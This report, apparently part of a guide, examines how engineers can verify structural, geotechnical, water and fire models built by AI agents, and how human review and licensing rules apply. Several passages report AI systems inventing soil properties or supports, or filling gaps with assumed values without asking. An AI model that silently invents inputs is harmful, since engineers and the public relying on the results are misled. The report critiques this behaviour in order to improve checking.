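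Gorbett and colleagues studied pairs of models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen. They used probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity instead of its written answer. With one type of probe, mixing families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

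The benefit is small because a checker from a different model family reduces only ρ in the formula. The p₁p₂ term remains, and it grows if the checker is less accurate. An office can reasonably require a different model to do the checking, but the checker's accuracy matters at least as much. These tests used general statements, so the figures may not apply to structural models.

A second model is often most useful when it disagrees with the first. In *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design*, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026) had agents build factory simulations that follow parts and vehicles from one event to the next. The agents produced a valid model in 93 of 108 attempts. The remaining errors were all silent, and only a comparison with reference models revealed all of them.

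In another test, an agent rebuilt a published model of a robotised welding workshop in two different simulation programs. Its results differed from those of the original, which experts had built, and the comparison exposed an error in the experts' model. After the correction, all the models agreed to within 1%. Agreement between the agent's two versions would have proved little, because the same agent built both, but their disagreement with the experts' model gave the researchers a reason to investigate.

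## What changes when the model includes soil, water or fire?

The checks so far mostly compare a model with its problem statement. That works well for a steel beam, because the steelmaker controls the stiffness and the statement can give it. A statement about a foundation also gives the strength of the clay, but that number is an estimate from a few samples. An agent can copy it correctly, apply the right formula and still report a capacity that the ground doesn't have. The roughness of an old water pipe and the heat from a burning stack of boxes are just as uncertain. In these fields, validation (checking whether the model represents the real thing) matters more than it does for a beam.

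### One foundation, two correct calculations

In *Geotechnical Parrot Tales (GPT)*, Kumar (2023) built an early geotechnical agent. Kumar first asked GPT-3, without tools, how much load a clay layer 5 m below ground could support under the Leaning Tower of Pisa, given a foundation 20 m in diameter. GPT-3 answered 6,037 MN, about 60 times Kumar's own figure of 98 MN. It invented the soil properties, made arithmetic errors and used the diameter as the radius.

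Kumar then gave the language model tools that read a soil report and calculate the shape factor, the bearing capacity and the maximum load. Bearing capacity is the pressure at which the soil fails. If the load arrives too quickly for water to escape from the clay, it depends on the undrained strength, Su, and a shape factor, s:

q = 5.14 × Su × s = 5.14 × 35 kPa × 1.11 = 199.7 kPa

The last tool assumed that the load spreads outwards by 1 m on each side for every 2 m of depth. The 20 m circle therefore becomes a 25 m circle at the clay, and the maximum load is

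Q = 199.7 × π × 25² / 4 = 98,000 kN, or 98 MN.

If the true strength is 25 kPa, the bearing capacity falls to 143 kPa and the maximum load to 70 MN. Both calculations are verified, so rechecking the code can't show which one applies. Only site evidence can, such as more samples, tests in the ground or the behaviour of nearby foundations. Kumar's tool used a single interpolated strength for a layer 12.5 m thick, so it is worth asking how much the measurements varied.

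The tower's weight is usually given as about 14,500 tonnes, or 142 MN. That is well above both answers, yet the tower is still standing, so the calculation must underestimate the load the ground can carry. It leaves out the weight of the soil around the foundation, which helps to hold the clay in place, and the strength that clay gains over the years as a load squeezes water out of it.

Other simplifications have the opposite effect and overstate the load that the foundation can safely carry. Kumar calls 98 MN the "maximum allowable load", but the calculation contains no safety factor. It also assumes that the load acts at the centre of the foundation, which is not true of a leaning tower. These problems come from the simplifications rather than from coding errors.

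### Agents that model soil

*GeoSim.AI* (Bekele, 2025) describes an assistant that turns text or a sketch into scripts for two slope-stability programs, ADONIS and HYRCAN. The paper includes demonstrations but no scored tests or success rate. When the user leaves out data, the assistant can fill the gaps with typical values. That may be acceptable for a first estimate, but the result then describes a typical slope instead of the user's. Asking for missing values, as Yarmohamadi's beam assistant does, is safer.

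In *Can ChatGPT implement finite element models for geotechnical engineering applications?*, Kim, Yun and Suh (2025) asked ChatGPT o1 to write finite element programs in which soil deformation and water flow affect each other, which makes them harder to code. The three problems were water pressure falling as a column of soil drains, a strip footing settling over time, and water seeping out of a column under gravity. The last closely follows a laboratory experiment from 1964.

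ChatGPT needed few corrections when it wrote code for FEniCS. In MATLAB, it had to write the element formulas and assemble the matrices itself, and it needed many more prompts or direct human help. Ready-made functions made the task much easier, as they did in FEM-Bench.

Kim and colleagues gave ChatGPT the governing equations, material laws, soil properties, boundary conditions and solution method. Their study therefore shows how well ChatGPT could implement an engineer's model, but gives little evidence of whether it could choose one. The choice of model can matter more than the code. The footing problem applies a load of 1,000 kPa to linear elastic soil. That pressure is about five times what the Pisa clay could carry in Kumar's calculation, but a linear elastic law does not include failure. If an engineer used the same law for soft clay under this load, a correct program would calculate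 a settlement even though the real footing would collapse.

*Domain adaptation of large language models for geotechnical applications*, a survey by Fan, Liu and Chen (2025), describes a similar division of work in pile design. ChatGPT made errors when it calculated pile capacities directly, but its Python code gave reliable results once the engineer had supplied the site data and refined the prompts.

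In *GeoMCP* (Bekele, 2026), an engineer rather than the language model supplies the formulas, storing each method as a "method card", a JSON file with its equations, units, assumptions, limits and literature sources. The language model chooses a card and supplies the inputs, and an ordinary program checks the units and does the calculation. A published foundation example for the European design code Eurocode 7 gives widths of 1.50, 1.21 and 1.74 m for three sets of safety factors, and the system matched each width to within 3 mm.

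The same example gives the groundwater depth as 1.5 m in its text but 2.5 m in its drawing. Bekele used the depth in the drawing because only that value reproduced the published answer. A real site has no published answer, so someone would have to measure the water level, which this kind of test leaves out.

### Watching and steering a running simulation

Some soil parameters can't be measured directly. The discrete element method represents sand as thousands of separate particles that press and rub against each other. Modellers calibrate the friction between these particles, adjusting it until the simulated sand behaves like a real sample. A single run can take hours, and most agents can't tell that something went wrong until it ends.

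*Connecting AI Agents to Live Discrete Element Simulations* describes a system that lets the agent inspect a simulation as it runs. A small server runs inside the simulation program, either the commercial PFC or the open-source YADE. When the agent requests a value, the server pauses the calculation between two time steps, so everything the agent reads comes from the same moment. The agent can also stop a run without losing the model. A human modeller can use the program at the same time, and the agent can read the commands the modeller types.

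The researchers asked the agent to calibrate a model of 5,000 spheres against a compression test on dense Toyoura sand. It could adjust four parameters: the packing density, the contact stiffness, the sliding friction and the rolling friction. It had three targets:

| Target | Laboratory value | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Stiffness at half the peak stress | 52.5 MPa | 25% |
| Peak stress difference | 403 kPa | 10% |
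| Rate of expansion at the peak | 0.67 | 0.10 |

In PFC, the first run gave a strength five times too high. The agent checked the side pressure before changing the friction, and found that it had risen to six times its intended value because the walls could not move outwards fast enough as the sand expanded. The agent discarded the run, corrected the walls and met all three targets on the fifth attempt. It was right to check the pressure first, because lowering the friction to compensate would have hidden the problem with the walls.

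The researchers then had seven language models do the task in YADE, three times each, with no human help. Twenty of the 21 sessions met the targets. In eight sessions, the agent stopped a run early because of something it had read. In two of these, the walls that should have loaded the sand weren't moving.

However, the agents were fitting four parameters to only three targets, so more than one combination of values can meet all three. The sliding friction ended between 0.42 and 0.57 in 19 of the successful sessions, but at 0.90 in another. Meeting the three targets doesn't establish which value is right, and the model with 0.90 might behave quite differently from the others under another kind of loading.

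A model can also meet the targets but miss other parts of the same test. In an earlier YADE session, the calibrated model reached its peak strength at 3.5% compression, whereas the real sand reached it at about 6.3%. The researchers reported the strain at peak strength but did not score it. Before using such a model in design, an engineer should use it to predict the results of a test not used in the calibration, perhaps one at a different pressure.

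### Water networks and rivers

Goldshtein, Perelman and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Water Distribution Systems Modeling and Decision-Making*, tested an agent that answers questions about water networks by writing Python code for EPANET, the standard simulator for such systems. They compared its answers on three networks with the output of human-written code.

With a detailed prompt and up to five attempts to fix errors, the agent answered every question that needed no simulation, such as how many pumps a network has. Accuracy fell as the questions became harder. The simplest version of the agent answered none of the questions that required changing the network before the simulation, such as by closing a pipe.

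Both sets of code used the same network models, so the scores measure how well the agent used EPANET. They can't be used to detect a wrong pipe roughness or water demand, so a utility would still have to compare the calculated pressures with gauge readings from its own pipes.

Some newer projects start from a model that has already been compared with measurements. *From Rule-based to Agentic* (2026) describes an agent that controls urban drainage to reduce flooding and sewer overflows. The paper uses a calibrated model in the drainage program SWMM. The calibration supports the agent's predictions for storms like those measured, but gives less support for a much larger storm.

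Agents can also attempt the calibration themselves. For a river, this means adjusting values such as the soil's capacity to hold water until the model reproduces the flow at a gauge. *HydroAgent* (2026) compared leading language models on four gauges and concluded that their main weakness was not knowing which parameter to change when, for instance, the simulated flow fell too quickly after a flood, rather than a lack of reasoning ability. The sand agents did better at this kind of judgement, but they had clear targets and only four parameters to adjust.

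### Fire simulation

Xu, Mohaddes and Wang (2024) describe FoamPilot, an agent for the fire simulator FireFOAM, in *LLM Agent for Fire Dynamics Simulations*. They ran each task five times with GPT-4o. The agent changed the size of a burner and the thickness of some cardboard boxes correctly every time. It changed the drag law for water droplets correctly in two of the five runs, and sent a job to a computing cluster successfully in only one. More complicated changes consistently failed. A current language model would probably do better.

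Xu and colleagues counted a run as correct if the agent did what an experienced user would have done. They did not compare the simulated fires with real ones. In the successful burner task, the agent doubled the burner's sides from 0.3 m to 0.6 m, which quadrupled its area. This makes the fire four times as powerful if the input fixes the heat released per square metre, but spreads the same power over a larger area if the input fixes the total heat. FireFOAM could run either case, so the user still has to say which one is meant.

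### Where each number came from

A soil strength needs a fuller source note than the inputs in the overhang beam summary, where a few words each were enough. The entry for "Su = 35 kPa" should give the borehole, the depth, the type of test and the spread of the results, and specify whether the value was measured, taken from a textbook or assumed by the agent. It should also specify whether the strength applies to fast loading or to slow loading, which gives water time to escape.

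Someone also has to check the method against the source it cites. The GeoMCP paper prints a method card for Terzaghi's bearing capacity theory. The card cites Terzaghi's 1943 book and assumes a rough foundation base. For clay without friction, it uses a factor of 5.14, but Terzaghi's factor for a rough base is 5.7. The lower value comes from another well-known solution and is cautious, so it would do little harm here. But it changes the result by about 11%, and a reader who saw only the citation would not notice.

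### Finding out which inputs matter

A sensitivity run changes one input and repeats the calculation. For the Pisa example, the results are:

| Change | Maximum load |
|---|---|
| None | 98 MN |
| Undrained strength 25 kPa instead of 35 | 70 MN |
| Clay at 4 m instead of 5 m | 90 MN |
| Shape factor 1.2 instead of 1.11 | 106 MN |
| Bearing factor 5.7 instead of 5.14 | 109 MN |

Here the strength of the clay matters most, so another soil test would help more than refining the formula. The size of each change should reflect how uncertain that input is. Changing every input by 10% would make an accurately known dimension look as important as a poorly known strength.

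The effect isn't always proportional. In the Eurocode 7 example, one set of safety factors reduces the sand's friction angle from 38° to 32°, which lowers the factor that multiplies the foundation's width from about 75 to 28. For sand like this, an error of a few degrees could outweigh any mistake that a mesh check would find. Agents are useful here because they can run dozens of variations with little effort, including cases where several inputs are unfavourable at once. The engineer should set the ranges, since an agent that has misjudged a parameter may also misjudge its uncertainty.

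### Comparing the model with measurements

The choice of score affects whether a comparison exposes an error. *AQUAH* (2025), which describes an agent that sets up river models and chooses their parameters, reports two scores against gauge data. One is the correlation between simulated and measured flows. The other is the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency:

NSE = 1 − Σ(measured − simulated)² / Σ(measured − mean measured)²

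A value of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means the model does no better than the average measured flow. Suppose a gauge records flows of 10, 20, 60 and 30 m³/s, and a model predicts exactly twice as much each time. The correlation is a perfect 1, but

NSE = 1 − 5,000 / 1,400 = −2.6.

An engineer who saw only the correlation might accept a model that predicts every flood at twice its measured size. The check should also include measurements that the agent did not use for calibration and could not see beforehand.

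### Stating the range of use

Each result should come with the conditions under which it applies. For Kumar's calculation, these would include fast loading, a central vertical load and clay of roughly uniform strength. The calculation does not cover settlement or tilt, which are the tower's best-known problems. For the calibrated sand, the evidence covers one density and one side pressure, up to the peak strength.

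GeoMCP's method cards have a place for such limits, and the Terzaghi card lists the method as suitable for centrally loaded, shallow foundations. But a written note can't stop an agent from using the card for a leaning tower. If a limit is a number, such as a maximum slope or pressure, the program should block calculations outside it. If the limit needs judgement, the agent should show it beside the result so the engineer can compare it with the site.

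## How far can human review be relied on?

Many of the checks described so far depend on an engineer comparing a model with a problem statement, a hand calculation or a site. Engineers have long checked each other's designs this way. They catch serious errors but also miss some, either because the review never covered the part that was wrong or because a computer had already supplied a believable answer. No published trial seems to have measured how often engineers find mistakes in agent-written models, so the evidence has to come from older studies of design checking, from failures, and from experiments with other kinds of AI advice.

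### Who checks a design

In the early 1970s, structures failed during erection at Yarra in Australia, Milford Haven in Wales, Koblenz in Germany and over the Danube in Austria. The British government then began to require a certificate that someone independent had checked the design and its calculations. Today the rules for structures on the UK's main roads are in CG 300, which Standards for Highways makes available online. The February 2025 version, which a newer one has since replaced, sorts structures into four categories:

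| Category | Typical structure | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A single span under 5 m | Another engineer, who may belong to the design team |
| 1 | A single span of 5 m to just under 20 m, without much skew | Another engineer, who may belong to the design team |
| 2 | Anything that does not fit the other categories | A separate team, which may belong to the same organisation |
| 3 | A span over 50 m, a movable bridge or an unconventional design | A team from a separate organisation |

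Even category 0 requires a second person to check the work, so neither a designer's own check nor an agent's self-verification would satisfy the rule. The checker must also build separate analysis models, so rerunning the agent's OpenSees file would not be enough. The checker and designer may compare results as they go but may not exchange calculation sheets. The approving authority agrees the basis of the design in advance but does not review the calculations, so the checker may be the only person besides the designer who does.

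In Germany, independent review extends to ordinary buildings. Almost every construction project needs it, according to *Independent inspection of structures*, a page by the engineering firm Schüßler-Plan. *Structural Safety and Failure Case Studies in Germany* (2022) describes the reviewer as an officially recognized individual who acts as a trustee of the public administration. The town of Heidenheim, in Baden-Württemberg, lists a minimum age of 35 and ten years of practice among the requirements. Under CG 300, by contrast, the designer proposes the category 3 checker and the authority agrees to the choice. Germans have also debated how far a firm's internal checks could replace independent ones, according to *Qualifications and internal checks versus independent proof of structural design* (2017).

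"Review" can mean two different jobs. STRUCTURE magazine (2015) describes a detailed check, in which a checker works through a document until both checker and designer accept it. A senior engineer then does a quality review, considering the overall approach without focusing on whether the mathematics is right. A quality review alone could easily miss a roller support that an agent had added to a beam.

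### IStructE's guide and certificate

IStructE's guide *Calculation models* (Calum Lockhart, May 2026) covers hand calculations, finite element models and automated design in one framework. IStructE presents calculations as a record of professional judgement and warns that failures often begin with a reasonable assumption, such as a boundary condition that nobody considered.

The IStructE certificate that accompanies the guide has three people in it. The designer confirms a self-check, a technical manager reviews the calculation package, and a chartered structural engineer checks it. The chartered engineer also states how deep the check went:

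- **Process:** the designer has done all the required analyses and calculations.
- **Spot checks:** key elements have no failure mode that would threaten life.
- **Basic:** the design has no failure mode that could lead to catastrophic collapse or significant damage.
- **Full detailed:** every element complies with the standards.

Without this statement, a signature could mean any of the four. The process level offers little protection against an agent's mistakes, because an agent can produce a complete set of calculations for the wrong structure. The overhang beam with the invented roller would pass at that level. Spot checks would find the roller only if the engineer happened to choose that beam.

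### Do the rules on language models still make sense?

In the guide's companion on language models, IStructE advises engineers to treat a model as an inexperienced junior, give it context and break the task into small steps. A checking engineer should treat its output as a graduate's work. Once a designer issues work for review, a competent chartered or licensed human must check it, and IStructE strongly discourages firms from using a language model for that check.

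For category 2 and 3 checks, IStructE requires the designer to record which language model they used, and the checker may not use that model or any tool built on it. Many in-house tools are wrappers around a commercial model, so two products with different names may share one. This goes further than CG 300's checking rules, which require separate analysis models but not different software.

The companion also says that language models "are not capable of reliably performing calculations", a claim that is now outdated. IStructE therefore recommends asking the model to explain the process and leaving the calculations to a human. The support it prints for this is an answer ChatGPT, running GPT-4, gave in June 2025 when asked about its own reliability. IStructE checked the answer before publishing it, but the answer is not a measurement of how reliably language models calculate.

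The claim was fair for GPT-4 when it answered directly. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) cites an evaluation on civil engineering exam questions in which GPT-4 got only 14% of the statics questions right. But ChatGPT's answer also listed writing code for calculations as something language models do well, and the language model in Liu and colleagues' beam agent only has to write such code.

Most of the rules do not need the claim:

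| IStructE's rule | Does it depend on poor calculation? | What an office could do with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the calculation to a human | Yes | Leave it to an established solver and check the input |
| Treat the output as a graduate's work | Partly | Check it as fully, but expect different mistakes |
| Have a qualified human check issued work | No | Keep the rule |
| Record the language model | No | Record its version, the prompt and the tools as well |
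| Use a different model for category 2 and 3 checks | No | Keep the rule, and build the checking model from the original brief |

Comparing a language model to a graduate helps reviewers decide how much to check more than what to look for. A graduate who doesn't know where to put a roller support will probably ask, while a language model usually picks a position and carries on. IStructE similarly warns that language models are overconfident and unlikely to ask for help.

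The rule about using different models is a sensible way to reduce shared blind spots, but the tests of paired models showed that models from different companies still share many errors. Agreement between two models may also persuade the human reviewer that a wrong result is right. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with help from AI systems. When a team's first answer was right, the AI advice misled it only 1.7% of the time overall, but more than 10% of the time when the AI systems agreed on a wrong answer. A checker whose second language model repeats the first one's mistake may therefore be worse off than a checker with no language model.

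### Measuring how well engineers check

The most direct experiments on structural checking date from the 1980s. *Human error in structural reliability* describes a test in which researchers planted several errors in a set of wind-load calculations for a low-rise frame and gave the calculations to practising structural engineers to check. The researchers compared the engineers' success in finding the errors with the size of each error, its effect on the design and the time spent. The results did not fit the era's mathematical models of checking, which the researchers judged too simple.

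Stewart and Melchers (1989), in *Checking Models in Structural Design*, compared self-checking, detailed independent checking and overview checking. Their data on self-checking came from a reassessment of undergraduates' exam answers, and the rest came from surveys of practising engineers. They proposed a separate model for each type of check, using error size, time and experience as factors, and called their results preliminary.

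*Error control in member design* simulated the design of a rafter for a steel portal frame to find out how good a check has to be. Checks with an efficiency between 0.6 and 0.9 improved reliability most, and two separate checks were often enough to virtually eliminate failures from human error. If efficiency means the share of errors that a check finds, and the two checks miss errors independently, between 1% and 16% of errors would still get through both. Presumably most of those would be too small to make the frame collapse.

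*Optimization of structural design checking* used a related cost model and recommended a thorough self-check plus an overview check, with an independent check added only if failure would be catastrophic. That advice does not transfer well to agents because it relies on a good self-check, and agents' own tests often miss errors, as the FEM-Bench failures showed. An overview check is also unlikely to make up for a poor self-check, because an error such as a single extra support is easy to miss in a large model.

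### A slab with less than half its reinforcement

In one CROSS case, the upper walls of a large house did not line up with the walls below, so a concrete transfer slab at first-floor level had to carry them. Building Engineer's *Cross Report* explains that the designer mistakenly modelled a blockwork wall as a concrete shell. In the software, the wall behaved like a stiff beam and helped carry the load across the slab. Real blockwork cannot do this reliably, so the analysis underestimated the deflection and the reinforcement needed.

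The designer then exported the slab from this three-dimensional model to a second program, and the error carried over. The finished slab had less than half the required reinforcement. It cracked and needed significant strengthening.

According to IStructE, nobody had checked the modelling concept or the results, done a basic hand calculation or reviewed the model independently, and no experienced engineer had overseen the final drawings. The case is therefore evidence of what happens without review, but it gives little evidence of how good a review would have been. However, a hand calculation that treated the wall only as a load should have exposed the shortage of steel.

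Other CROSS reports describe reviews that worked. In Building Engineer's *Concern over construction sequence of concrete frame*, peer reviewers found that a designer had not properly considered the order in which a multi-storey building would be built on its transfer slab. In Building Engineer's *CROSS UK Report 1301*, reviewers found engineers feeding results from a finite element model into spreadsheets meant only for uniformly loaded slabs. Both engineering teams chose the wrong method, a mistake that an agent's consistency checks would probably have missed. Reporting to CROSS is voluntary, so these cases can't be used to estimate what share of errors reviewers find.

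### The bridge at Florida International University

On 15 March 2018, the 53 m main span of an unfinished pedestrian bridge in Miami fell onto the road below and killed six people. Its designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers, had miscalculated both the load on the joint where the last diagonal met the deck and the joint's strength. According to ENR's *Final collapse report details Miami bridge team's failures*, the true load on the joint was nearly twice what FIGG had calculated.

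The design had been through an independent peer review. Under CG 300, the bridge would have been in category 3, both for its span and for its post-tensioned concrete. Florida's rules likewise required a separate firm to verify the design with a different program or method. That firm, Louis Berger, built its own finite element model in the program ADINA, so the review appeared to have the independence that a good check needs.

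The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019) explains what went wrong with the review. Louis Berger bid $110,000 for it, then accepted FIGG's offer of $61,000 for the same scope and cut its schedule from ten weeks to seven. Its model treated the completed bridge as one structure and left out the joints and the stages of construction, but the bridge failed at a joint during construction.

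The reviewing engineer told investigators that he or she had suggested analysing the joints, but that the agreed budget and time did not cover it. Louis Berger still signed and sealed a letter certifying that the plans complied with the requirements. Florida's transportation department had never qualified the firm to review complex concrete bridges, although the department's website wrongly listed the firm as qualified.

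The independent check of the Miami bridge covered its main members but not its joints. The NTSB concluded that the collapse might not have happened if Florida's manual had explicitly required a qualified reviewer to check the forces at every joint. An office that uses agents should therefore ask reviewers to list the results they recalculated and the parts they left out, because the label "independently checked" could lead engineers to rely on parts that no one reviewed.

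Changes made after a review need to be reviewed too. When the bridge fell, workers were tightening steel rods in the diagonal to try to deal with growing cracks. FIGG regarded this as a return to an earlier condition and did not get an independent review. The equivalent with an agent would be a small correction to a model that an engineer had already approved. The correction may take the agent only a minute, but the engineer's approval does not cover the corrected model.

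### Do people catch a computer's mistakes?

Automation bias is the tendency to trust automated output too much and to discount evidence against it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people made decisions with AI advice that was correct 75% of the time. They rejected about 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the correct advice. Richer presentations of the advice made people follow it more often but did not help them distinguish correct advice from wrong advice.

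If reviewers behaved the same way with 200 structural models, two of them wrong, they would reject about 55 sound models and probably accept at least one faulty one. This is an illustration rather than a forecast, because engineers who know their subject and have time to calculate might do far better.

Expertise seems to help people resist wrong AI advice. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), misleading advice lowered accuracy from 51% to 34% in an art task for non-experts, and from 51% to 44% in a professional dermatology task, but the tasks were too different to compare directly. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) gave tutors and laypeople the same questions about teaching. When they saw only the AI's answer and it was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the laypeople 75.5%.

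But some evidence suggests that people do not always trust automated advice too readily. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) identified nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), both military cadets and members of the public rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice.

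However, that experiment measured only whether people followed a wrong recommendation, not whether they noticed a problem that the system had failed to mention. A reviewer of an agent's model mostly faces unmentioned problems, such as the extra roller. Noticing such problems may be harder than rejecting bad advice, and the studies above provide little evidence about it.

These studies also provide little evidence about engineers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of the field, found that most studies had used novices. A useful trial would repeat the planted-error experiment with agent-written models, some correct and some faulty, and record the errors found, the false alarms and the time taken.

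Until someone tests how often reviewers catch faulty models, an office could run a small test on its own reviewers. Their confidence is a poor substitute. *TrussTutor-Bench* reports a survey of statics students in which 84.2% believed they could judge whether an AI-generated solution was correct, but they may be wrong. The office would need more than a handful of faulty models, because a reviewer who finds nine out of ten could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%.

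Working conditions also affect how well people review. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI system's errors when a correction took extra effort. Rejecting a model should therefore be as easy as accepting it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites mixed evidence on time pressure, which increased reliance on automation in some studies and reduced it in others. In Miami, the shortage of time was harmful because it narrowed the review.

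### Code, model or fresh calculation?

A reviewer can read the agent's code, inspect the finished model, or recalculate the results without using the agent's work. The times in this table are rough estimates, except for the 17 minutes. In the study by Geng and colleagues, one of the researchers took more than 17 minutes to code a small plane frame by hand.

| Method | Good for finding | Likely to miss | Time per model |
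|---|---|---|---|
| Read the code | Wrong commands and solver settings | A missing load in a long script | Minutes for a beam, hours for a thousand lines |
| Inspect the model | Wrong supports, loads, members and sections | Solver settings that the display does not show | About 5 minutes for a small frame |
| Calculate by hand | Large errors in the chosen results | Errors in results that nobody chose | About 10 minutes |
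| Build a second model | Any error that changes the compared results | Errors in the brief itself | More than 17 minutes for a small frame |

For most jobs, inspecting the model and doing a hand calculation seems the best use of review time. Code review makes more sense for the parts that stay the same from job to job. For example, Luo and colleagues' system runs ten standard problems to test the code that connects the agent to OpenSees. Engineers can review that code once and then spend their time on the model.

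Reviewers should do the hand calculation before they see the agent's answer. For the overhang beam, an engineer who has already written down "8 kN, downward" will notice a reaction of 0.48 kN at once. Under CG 300, the checker similarly works from separate models and can work in parallel with the designer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) found that combining independent human and AI judgements gave better accuracy than showing people the AI's advice.

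None of this is difficult for one model, but it becomes difficult when an agent produces dozens. The plane-frame system of March 2026 took 75 to 194 seconds per frame, so it could produce 18 to 48 frames in an hour. An engineer who took 17 minutes to build a second model of each frame would need 5 to 14 hours for them all.

If the frames are variations on one design, the engineer can check the base model thoroughly and then use a program to confirm that each variation differs only where it should. A mistake in the base model would affect every variation, so the thorough check is worth the time.

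Two hundred unrelated models are harder to check. Checking a random sample works poorly when errors are rare. If two of the 200 are wrong and the engineer checks 20, the chance of picking at least one wrong model is only 19%. To raise it to 95%, the engineer would have to check 155. Giving every model a short inspection is better, with the second models saved for structures where a failure would do the most harm. At 5 minutes each, the inspections alone would take about 17 hours. An office that can't spare that time would do better to ask its agent for fewer models.

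## Who answers for a result that an agent produced?

In the United States, the licensed engineer who sealed the documents is normally responsible for the design, even if it is based on a faulty model that got past every check and reviewer. Each state has a board that licenses professional engineers and disciplines those who break its rules, but an agent can't hold a licence. The professional bodies agree that the engineer stays responsible, but they differ on how closely the engineer has to be involved while the agent works.

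### The seal and responsible charge

An engineer takes responsibility for drawings, calculations and reports by applying a seal, which is a physical or digital stamp. Engineers may seal only work that was under their responsible charge. The model law written by NCEES, the national council of state licensing boards, defines responsible charge as "the direct control and personal supervision of engineering work", according to the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE).

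The National Society of Professional Engineers holds that an engineer in responsible charge must be actively engaged "from conception to completion" and make the engineering decisions, personally or through others they direct and control. An engineer who reviews the finished documents without having taken part in the design is not in responsible charge by this standard.

Digital seals need particular care when an agent can access the office's files. NCEES's *Motions to Be Presented at the 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) reprints the model rule on digital signatures as it then stood. The rule requires the signature to be under the sole control of the person using it and to become invalid if any data in the signed document changes. An office should therefore keep its signing credentials where the agent can't use them. If the agent corrects a sealed document, the engineer has to review and sign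 it again.

An engineer who seals work without having responsible charge of it risks discipline. According to ethics training material from North Carolina's transportation department, NCDOT (2026), the state's board can, among other measures, restrict the engineer's area of practice or require additional education or a new examination.

### What the professional bodies have published

The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) states in *Policy Statement 573* (2024) that civil engineers must keep responsibility for planning, design, construction and operation, and that AI "cannot be held accountable". The statement doesn't explain how an engineer should supervise an AI tool.

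NCEES adopted a more detailed statement in August 2025, according to its *Licensure Exchange* (2025). The full text appears in the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors' *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026). Under the statement, licensed engineers keep ultimate responsibility and must not use AI to practise outside their competence. They must check an AI result independently before using it, and should document the methods, data sources and assumptions behind it. The duty to check falls on the licensed engineer, so an agent's self-verification would not be enough.

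The statement is not law. NCEES leaves it to the state boards to write specific guidelines or rules. The Idaho board told its licensees in January 2026 that Idaho had not adopted the statement into law or rule, although the board thought it prudent to share the statement.

NCEES could have added AI to its model law and rules at its annual meeting in August 2026, but the papers for the meeting show no plan to do so. NCEES's *Action Items and Conference Reports* (2026) lists 96 motions, and none has AI in its title. Thirteen of them would amend the model law or rules directly, on matters such as references, examinations and licence renewal. The committee that maintains the model law had 16 tasks for the year, and none concerned AI. NCEES published these papers before the vote, and delegates could still propose new motions, so the papers don't show what the council adopted.

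One proposal on the agenda defines "significant structures" for states that want to reserve some work for specially licensed structural engineers. The definition includes any building designed with nonlinear time-history analysis, which calculates the building's response to an earthquake moment by moment. An agent may make it easy for a general civil engineer to produce such an analysis, but in a state that adopted the restriction, that engineer might not be allowed to seal the design.

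### An engineer who used AI twice

In the NSPE ethics board case *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineer Practice* (2025), a client asked "Engineer A", an experienced environmental engineer, for a report on a groundwater contaminant and design documents for changes to groundwater infrastructure. Engineer A had relied on a mentor to review drafts, but the mentor had retired. Engineer A used AI software to draft the report and an unfamiliar AI drafting tool to prepare the design documents.

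Engineer A checked the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles and searching for copied text, but gave the plans only a cursory review and made some adjustments for the site. The client found misaligned dimensions in the plans, which also lacked the safety features that local regulations required.

The ethics board judged the two jobs differently. It found that Engineer A had kept direction and control of the report, because Engineer A was competent in the subject and had checked the draft much as one would check an intern's. But Engineer A had uploaded the client's information without permission and had not documented the technical sources, so the board called this use of AI "partly ethical, and partly unethical".

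The board objected that Engineer A had failed to maintain responsible charge before sealing the plans. It had no objection to the drafting tool itself. The board again compared AI to an intern. The engineer should set guidelines and constraints for the solution, challenge the recommendations and understand the results before accepting them. AI-generated technical work needs at least as much scrutiny as human work.

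The board's reasoning on confidentiality is too broad. It treated uploading data to "open-source" software as almost the same as making the data public. But "open-source" describes who may use and change the program's code, not who can see the data. Confidentiality depends on where the program runs and who keeps the data. An office that runs an open language model on its own computers need not share its data with anyone.

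The opinion is also inconsistent about whether engineers must tell clients that they used AI. The board wrote in its discussion that AI had shaped the documents so much that disclosure was warranted, but it concluded that engineers have no professional or ethical obligation to disclose unless the contract requires it, though they should consider doing so. Disclosure seems the better policy for agent-written models, because the client's reviewer can then look for invented supports and omitted loads. It usually takes no more than a sentence in the calculation report.

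This was an ethics opinion. NSPE is a professional society, and only a licensing board can restrict or revoke a licence.

### North Carolina's guidelines

The most demanding guidance comes from North Carolina. Its Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors approved the *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* on July 16, 2025. The guidelines build on the state's existing rule that engineers may seal only work in their responsible charge. An engineer who uses AI must exercise direct control, fully oversee the data inputs and "be capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program".

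Under the rule on inputs, engineers may give an AI system only data that a licensee has verified as accurate and complete, and any change to the data must happen with the licensee's knowledge. If an agent looks up a steel section in an online catalogue, fills a gap in a soil report with a typical strength, or changes a load while repairing a script, the model then contains a number that no licensee has verified. To comply, the engineer would have to approve each such number before the result is used. This is one more reason for an agent to list its assumptions before it runs the solver.

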